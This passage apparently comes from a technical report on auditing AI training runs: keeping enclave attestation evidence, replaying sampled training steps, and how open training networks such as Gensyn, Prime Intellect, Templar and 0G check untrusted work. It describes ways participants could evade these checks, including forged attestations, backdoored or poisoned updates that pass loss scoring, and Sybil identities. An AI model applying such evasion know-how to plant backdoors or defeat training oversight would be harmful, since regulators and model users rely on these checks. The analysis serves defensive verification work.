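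The regulator should therefore save the collateral in April. *Follow Up*, a post on the forum of the blockchain research group Flashbots, argues for putting Intel's signed tables on a public blockchain to hold Intel accountable for them. That would also let outsiders confirm which rules applied on a given date.

The original quote is worth saving too, because a stored verdict can be incomplete. In the recoveries of late 2024 and August 2025, Intel's library sometimes left out advisories about the TDX software. Intel fixed this in late 2025. A regulator that had kept only the list of advisories could have missed the important one, but if it had also kept the quote, it could run the corrected library on it.

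### Verdicts that outlast the evidence

Some verifiers, such as Automata's contracts, let whoever submits a zero-knowledge proof choose which version of Intel's table to use and also select an older version of the program that checked the quote. This is useful for repeating an April judgement in October. But a developer who makes the choice can pick a table from before the disclosure, so the regulator has to set the table number and program version itself.

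Other systems reuse the result of an earlier check. After the rollup Jovay has fully checked a quote, it can store the attestation key and check little more than the signature and the measurement on later quotes from that key. This saves gas, but Jovay would still accept a key it stored in April after the October disclosure. OpenZeppelin (2025) notes that the design relies on Jovay's owner to delete the affected keys promptly. It also warns that deleting a full list of 10,000 keys at once could exceed Ethereum's block gas limit, which might have stopped the owner from doing so in an emergency. Jovay has since changed the code.

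A zero-knowledge proof that a quote passed under April's table will still be correct in October, even if the quote no longer passes. A regulator that kept only the proof may be unable to check whether the vendor has since revoked the machine's certificate, because the proof may hide the certificate. The regulator can ask for a new proof that uses October's collateral, but the developer can supply one only if it still has the quote. The developer may also need the quote if the zkVM's makers freeze a flawed version, because the old proof will then stop passing even when nothing is wrong with the quote.

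### Checking the April run again

A hybrid design lets the regulator check the training itself, not just reassess the signature. The developer committed to the transcript in April, so it can't rewrite the record after learning about the flaw. In October, the regulator can pick random steps and have them replayed on a sound machine, such as a patched enclave, another vendor's enclave or its own computer. The developer could also prove the steps in zero knowledge, as long as the original run used arithmetic that the proof system can handle. If the sampled steps pass, the claim depends much less on the broken chip.

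This works only for designs that kept suitable commitments:

- AFTUNE's client already holds the hashes it needs to repeat an audit in a different enclave.
- A hash chain signed by an enclave is just as useful once the regulator has a copy. Even if the signature has become worthless, the commitments still fix the developer's account of the run.
- With a Laminator training card, the regulator would have to repeat all the training.
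- GOAT's snapshots carry a code that reveals tampering, but such codes normally depend on a secret key. A developer who had read the enclave's memory could have altered a snapshot and computed a new code for it.

If the regulator receives the list of commitments only after the disclosure, it has to compare the list with a hash-chain root that it received, or that somebody timestamped, in April.

Suppose the developer trained a model with 2 billion weights for 18,000 steps, and the regulator wants to check 300 of those steps. For each one, the developer needs the exact state of the model before that step. If the run is exactly reproducible, the developer can recreate the state by rerunning training from the last checkpoint before the step, and the commitments will show whether the result is right. At four bytes per number, the weights and the two values the Adam optimiser stores for each weight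 take up 24 gigabytes.

| Checkpoint saved | Storage | Training to rerun for 300 random checks |
|---|---|---|
| Every 1,000 steps | 432 gigabytes | Nearly the whole run |
| Every 10 steps | 43 terabytes | About 1,650 steps, or 9% of the run |

With few checkpoints, the checks are so spread out that the developer has to repeat almost the whole training run. Replaying all of it would then be simpler, if the regulator trusted the machine doing the replay. More frequent checkpoints reduce how much training a later audit has to repeat, but someone has to pay to store them for years.

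A sampled audit is weaker than an unbroken enclave because it checks only some training steps, while the enclave attests to all of them. If the developer had the enclave's key in April, only the sampled steps have independent support. Random checks would probably miss a single false step, which could be enough to replace the whole model. The regulator should therefore also compare neighbouring checkpoints and replay the stretches of training where the weights changed most. This would probably expose a replacement model but might miss a small backdoor.

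Replay also can't re-verify every claim in the attestation. It can show that the declared data and code produce the model the regulator holds, but not what else the data centre did in April. To establish that, the regulator needs evidence from April that didn't come from the enclave, such as network taps or power readings.

Replay also cannot undo a leak. Someone who saved an encrypted copy of the weights may still be able to decrypt it years later. SGX.Fail warns of a similar risk with Secret Network's master key.

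### What to keep, and who could delete it

Intel's guidance on grace periods is for services deciding whether to accept a machine that is running now. It sets no retention period for the evidence from a finished job, so a regulator can't simply adopt it for past training runs. The regulator might divide the evidence for a later audit as follows.

| What to keep | Why | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
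| The quote, certificates and April collateral | To repeat the old judgement and make a new one | The regulator |
| The list of commitments and the timestamp | To stop the developer rewriting the record | The regulator, with public copies of the hashes |
| The training code, settings and software libraries | To rebuild the approved program and reproduce its results | The developer and, if possible, the regulator |
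| The dataset and the random values used in commitments | To open the commitments and replay batches | The developer, with an encrypted copy elsewhere |
| Checkpoints, including the optimiser state | To start a replay partway through the run | The developer, with an encrypted copy elsewhere |

The regulator's files are small, but the developer's are much larger, and a developer that cheated has a reason to lose them. As in *ReplayAudit*, the regulator should count missing records as a failed check, though this may have little effect if the developer has gone bankrupt or the model is already on thousands of computers. Storing an encrypted copy with an independent company would help, but the company could also lose or delete it. The regulator also needs to arrange access to the decryption key, because the developer could make the copy useless by destroying the only key.

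An honest developer may also have to delete training data, for example if a privacy law requires it to remove someone's personal data. Nobody could then replay the batches that contained that data. The developer could prove or replay those batches before deleting the data, but the evidence would then depend on the tools available at that time.

The records should probably last for as long as anyone relies on the claim, which could be the working life of the model and of any models derived from it. Intel released its Skylake processors in 2015, and Downfall, a flaw that affects them, became public in 2023. By then, Skylake had reached the end of its life, and van Schaik and colleagues list no fix for it. If a developer had attested a run on one of those chips in 2016, the regulator might have needed the checkpoints seven years later.

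## How do open training networks check work from strangers?

In an open training network, anyone with suitable computers can join a run over the internet and earn money for the work, usually in the network's own cryptocurrency, without giving a name. A regulator can ask a known developer for its records years after a training run, but may have nobody to ask when the run took place on an open network.

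Open training networks pay participants for the work they claim to have done, which gives them a reason to cheat by skipping it. Participants own their machines, so nobody stops them from attaching a device to the memory. One person can also register many identities, then use them to confirm each other's false results or to rejoin after the network has excluded one of them.

Gensyn and Prime Intellect check whether a participant did the computation that the network specified, while Templar checks whether the result improves the model. If a participant adds useful data of its own, the result will fail a replay but may earn a reward under Templar's test. A regulator who wants to know what went into a model needs a check on the computation, because an update trained on forbidden data can still improve the model.

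### How large does a deposit have to be?

Most of these networks rely partly on money. Suppose cheating saves a participant G dollars, and the network catches the cheat with probability p and then takes L dollars. On average, cheating doesn't pay when

p × L > G.

(The condition that Chan and colleagues give for inference differs slightly, because a cheat who gets caught there loses the gain as well.) If inventing a result saves $10 of computing, the loss has to exceed these amounts:

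| Chance of detection | Loss needed to deter the cheat |
|---|---|
| 100% | $10 |
| 10% | $100 |
| 1% | $1,000 |
| 0.1% | $10,000 |

The chance of detection depends on how often the network checks jobs and how reliably the check catches cheating. A network that checks 1% of jobs with a test that misses half of all cheats must make those it catches lose over $2,000 to deter cheating.

The same calculation applies to repeated cheating. With a 1% chance of detection per job, a participant who cheats on every job is caught after about 100 jobs on average, having saved about $1,000. If they then lose a $500 deposit, they are still about $500 ahead and can return under a new identity.

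Deposits large enough to deter laziness may also do little to deter sabotage. If someone offers a participant $50,000 to plant a backdoor and the chance of detection is 1%, the deposit must exceed $5 million to deter them.

### Gensyn: other participants repeat the job

Gensyn's method for checking work is Verde, the dispute procedure described earlier. Several participants run the same job, and at least one of them must be honest. Arun and colleagues suggest that a smart contract could act as the referee.

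This guarantee is weaker if one person can hold several identities. If someone controls 20% of a large network's identities and the network assigns two at random to each job, that person controls both on 4% of jobs, and no dispute will arise on those jobs. Assigning three reduces the share to 0.8% but requires another full run of each job.

Gensyn's mainnet, the version of its blockchain that handles real money, seems to have launched in April 2026. Digital Money Box's *Gensyn Mainnet Goes Live as Delphi AI Markets Launch* quotes a 22 April post from Delphi, Gensyn's first major application, saying it was live on the mainnet. Binance's *Gensyn's Vision* gives the same date. The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* differs somewhat, putting the mainnet a few weeks after Delphi's launch.

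However, Gensyn (2026) describes Delphi as a market where users bet on outcomes and AI models settle the bets, so it is not a market for training. Anyone can check a model's decision by rerunning it. This uses Gensyn's reproducible arithmetic but is much less work than repeating a training run.

In December 2025, Gensyn claimed that its test network had trained over two million models. That figure is little evidence of how well the checks work. The company's roadmap reserved payments of real value for the mainnet, so people on the test network had less to gain by cheating.

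### Prime Intellect: a fingerprint of generated text

Prime Intellect gives strangers a smaller part of the job. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-weight model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts maths and coding problems and training makes successful attempts more likely. Strangers ran the model to generate the attempts. Machines that Prime Intellect trusted checked them, computed the gradients and updated the weights, so no stranger could submit a false gradient directly.

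A participant could still save money by using a smaller model. To catch this, each attempt comes with a short fingerprint called a TOPLOC proof, which isn't a zero-knowledge proof. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, designed it to tolerate rounding differences between GPUs. It works as follows:

1. As the model writes, the participant's software takes the output of the last layer once every 32 tokens.
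2. It picks the 128 largest values, because rounding disturbs large values less than small ones.
3. It encodes their positions and sizes in 258 bytes. Storing that layer's output for all 32 tokens would take about 262,000.
4. A validator runs the finished text through the correct model and compares its own values with the encoded ones.

The validator already has the whole text, so it can process all the tokens at once instead of generating them one by one. Jaghouar and colleagues say this makes checking up to 100 times as fast as generating. Producing the fingerprints slowed participants by about 1%.

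The validator mainly compares the numbers' exponents, which give their rough size, as the 5 does in 3 × 10⁵. It accepts up to 38 mismatches among the 128 values. In Ong and colleagues' tests, honest runs on different GPUs and software produced at most 28 mismatches. Changing the prompt produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125. The method never rejected an honest run or accepted an altered one on the models, prompts and number formats they tested.

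Those perfect scores don't cover every way to cheat. Ong and colleagues say that slight fine-tuning is much harder to detect, and that the margin for detecting 8-bit arithmetic is small. In reinforcement learning, the model changes slightly at each step, so TOPLOC might not catch a participant who used a version from a few steps earlier.

TOPLOC also has a known gap. A participant can write the text with a weaker model, then run it through the correct model once to get a valid fingerprint. To detect this, INTELLECT-2's validators check the probability that the correct model assigns to each token. When the correct model wrote the text, most of these probabilities are close to 1. Text from a weaker model produces a second cluster near 0, because it contains tokens the correct model would rarely choose.

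Other checks guard against simpler ways to cheat. Each attempt must either reach the maximum length or finish with an end marker to which the model gave a probability above 10%, so participants can't save computing by cutting attempts short. A fixed formula uses the participant's address, the training step and the number of attempts already submitted to select the problems, so participants can't choose easy ones. However, someone who can create many addresses might search for one that is assigned easy problems.

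The rewards look like a weaker point. Participants' machines run the tests on generated code, and the listed checks require only that the reported rewards fall within set limits. Unless a validator repeats the tests, a participant could apparently report wrong answers as correct and so train the model to produce them.

Every attempt has a fingerprint, but validators can save work by checking only a random sample. Participants earn rewards for valid batches and face penalties for invalid ones. Prime Intellect can also block a misbehaving machine from downloading new weights.

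A regulator could use these checks as evidence about where the training data came from. But it would have to trust Prime Intellect for every weight update, because the company runs both the trainer and the validators.

### Templar: payment for reducing the error

Templar lets strangers submit the updates themselves. It began as a project on Bittensor, a blockchain divided into specialised networks called subnets. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe Templar's scoring system, Gauntlet, in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. They argue that exact replay would punish participants who improve on the standard procedure, for example by processing more data than required.

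In each round, participants train their own copies of the model and upload compressed updates to cloud storage. Validators, who put up a deposit, score a sample of them. If θ is the current model, Δ the update and D a small set of texts, the score is

S = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D),

where L is the model's error, or loss, and β scales the update down to make the measurement less noisy. Suppose the loss on random texts is 2.500 before the update and 2.498 after it. The score is then 0.002. Scores vary a lot from round to round, so the validator ranks the participants it has just tested and adjusts a long-term rating, much as chess players gain and lose rating points.

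To catch copying, the system assigns each participant its own texts and measures the loss on those too. If that loss falls from 2.500 to 2.495, the update helped more on the assigned texts than on random ones, which suggests that the participant trained on them. A copied update should help about equally on both, so over many rounds the copier's compliance score stays near zero. The system multiplies the rating by this score to get the final result.

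The validators tested five participants per round in the first run, which trained a model of 1.2 billion weights over 20,000 rounds. They made quicker checks on more participants, looking for late or badly formatted updates and for models that were out of sync. Each failure multiplied a participant's compliance score by 0.75, so five in a row reduced it to 24% of its starting value. The 15 participants with the highest scores contributed to the model.

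Payment depends on the square of a participant's lead over the lowest score. A participant with a lead of 10 points gets a weight of 100, while ten identities with a lead of 1 point each get a total weight of 10. This discourages people from splitting their computers among many identities. It might not stop someone from training one update on the texts assigned to two identities and submitting slightly different copies under both, because each copy would fit its assigned texts.

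### What a loss score misses

An update that teaches a backdoor could still reduce the loss on ordinary text, which lacks the trigger, and so earn a good score. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that their system may miss some malicious behaviour, and that one bad update may get through before the score falls. They limit the damage by scaling all updates to the same size, which gives each of the 15 contributors less than 7% of the total. Someone with several identities among the 15 would get a larger share.

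In their simulations, the ratings could identify a participant who processed twice as much data and one whose model was three rounds behind. The simulations didn't include a backdoor, so there is no measured detection rate for the attack that would probably worry a regulator most.

Templar's penalty is mainly lost income. Lidin and colleagues' 2025 paper describes deposits for validators but not for ordinary participants, although 0G, which promotes a competing network, says that Bittensor participants lose a deposit for bad work. If the paper's account is complete, L in the deposit formula is the value of a good rating plus the cost of earning another one. That may deter a participant who wants a steady income, but not one who joined to do harm.

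The method works at a fairly large scale. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports training a model of 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens, with at least 70 identities contributing over the run. Each participant needed at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. The model scored 67.1% on one widely used test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023.

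On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the system used updates from 16.9 of them. The system leaves out poor updates as well as dishonest ones and uses at most 20 per round, so the difference doesn't show how many participants cheated.

At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the run took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, nearly half the strict treaty threshold of 10²⁴. BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that decentralised runs are about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs but are growing 20-fold a year, while frontier runs are growing fivefold. If both rates continued, the gap would close in about five years.

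A regulator could learn very little from the scores about what data such a model was trained on. In the 1.2-billion-weight run, the researchers couldn't measure how much data each participant had processed. A participant could have trained on exploit texts as well as its assigned texts and still earned a good score.

### Who checks the validators?

Bittensor combines the scores of several validators to set payments, so one dishonest validator has limited influence over who gets paid. But in the system that Lidin and colleagues described in 2025, the validator with the largest deposit supplied the official checkpoints and the list of contributors, so participants and anyone using the model had to trust that validator. CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO* reports that the Opentensor Foundation controls the approval of new blocks on the underlying blockchain.

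This control became the subject of a public dispute in April 2026, when Covenant AI, the company behind Templar, announced that it was leaving Bittensor. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, said that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves kept authority over the network. According to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*, Steeves denied one of the main allegations, that he had suspended payments to Covenant AI's subnets, and said he had no power to do so. Dare and Steeves had both worked on the Gauntlet paper.

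Another Bittensor subnet, IOTA, divides a model among participants so each holds only some of its layers. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, point out that this makes individual contributions hard to separate, because each participant's output depends on the others'. They propose sampling different routes through the participants and assessing how each one affects the loss.

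Lidin and colleagues report that Nous Research's Psyche network allowed only approved participants to join the run that produced Consilience, a model with 40 billion weights. This restriction avoids part of the problem of checking strangers' work. They don't describe how Psyche checks the work of approved participants. The run shows that a model of that size can be trained over the internet, but not that the network could safely accept strangers.

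### 0G: an enclave in a stranger's house

0G's network is the only one of the five that relies on trusted hardware. In its design, participants bid for a training job and run it inside enclaves, which attest every training step. Other participants verify the attestation before they apply the update. A blockchain stores the history.

0G calls this "deterministic verification" and says customers don't have to assume that participants will act rationally. The signature check is deterministic in that the same quote and collateral always give the same result, but a quote forged with a genuine key also passes every time.

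The machine's owner is best placed to steal that key, using equipment like TEE.fail's, which costs less than $1,000. Suppose honest training costs $20 a day in computing and forged quotes let an owner avoid it. The equipment would pay for itself within 50 days on one machine, or within a day if the owner used it on 50 machines. Whether the owner cheats would then depend on economic incentives, which 0G wanted to avoid relying on.

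According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the WireTap researchers recommended not letting "arbitrary entities" join as trusted nodes, which conflicts with 0G's whole approach. Custody endorsements would help, but would exclude people whose machines nobody vouches for. The essay also notes that a network can let anyone start a node while every node runs in Google's US data centres.

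The enclaves that 0G lists, Intel SGX, AMD SEV and Arm TrustZone, protect CPU work. 0G puts the overhead of modern enclaves below 10%, but that doesn't include the much larger slowdown from moving training from a GPU to a CPU. 0G would probably need GPU enclaves and a reliable way to bind their reports to the CPU's. It cites a model with 107 billion weights as evidence that decentralised training can be fast, but gives no measurements of training inside enclaves.

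Enclaves would still stop participants who know how to edit a program but not how to attack a chip. Making cheating harder in this way would be useful, but 0G claims much more.

### Does any network combine hardware with replay or proofs?

None of the five published designs combines enclaves with replay or zero-knowledge proofs. 0G recommends using enclaves and financial incentives together, but a penalty works only if somebody detects the false work, and a forged attestation quote would hide that work from the enclave check.

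0G could fix this by having a participant with a different owner replay random parts of each job. If forging saves $20 a day and the replay has a 5% chance of catching it each day, losing more than $400 when caught would make forgery unprofitable. The detection rate would no longer depend on the chip, but the network would still have to prevent one person from controlling both participants.

Replay suits open networks better than it suits a secretive developer, because a second participant could repeat the work without learning any secrets. Templar's participants already hold the whole model, and Prime Intellect published INTELLECT-2's weights, code and data. The main obstacle is the cost of the extra computing. Allen and colleagues conclude that decentralised projects still need more rigorous cost comparisons with centralised ones.

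| Network | What the check examines | Who checks, and how often | Penalty | Largest model in the work described | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gensyn | Hashes of training states | Other participants repeat the job; a referee settles disputes | Rejection of the false result; Gensyn plans to use its token for deposits | 8 billion weights, LoRA only, in tests | Replay |
| Prime Intellect | TOPLOC fingerprints and token probabilities | The company's validators, on every batch or a random sample | Lost reward and a further penalty | 32 billion | Partial recomputation, statistical tests and payments |
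| Templar | Effect of an update on the loss | Validators; five participants per round in the first run | Lower score, less pay and exclusion from the update | 72 billion | Loss scoring and payments |
| Psyche | Whether a participant has approval to join | The organisers, before the run | Not described | 40 billion | Approved participants |
| 0G | Enclave attestations | Other participants, at every step | Rejection of the update | None reported inside enclaves | Trusted hardware and payments |
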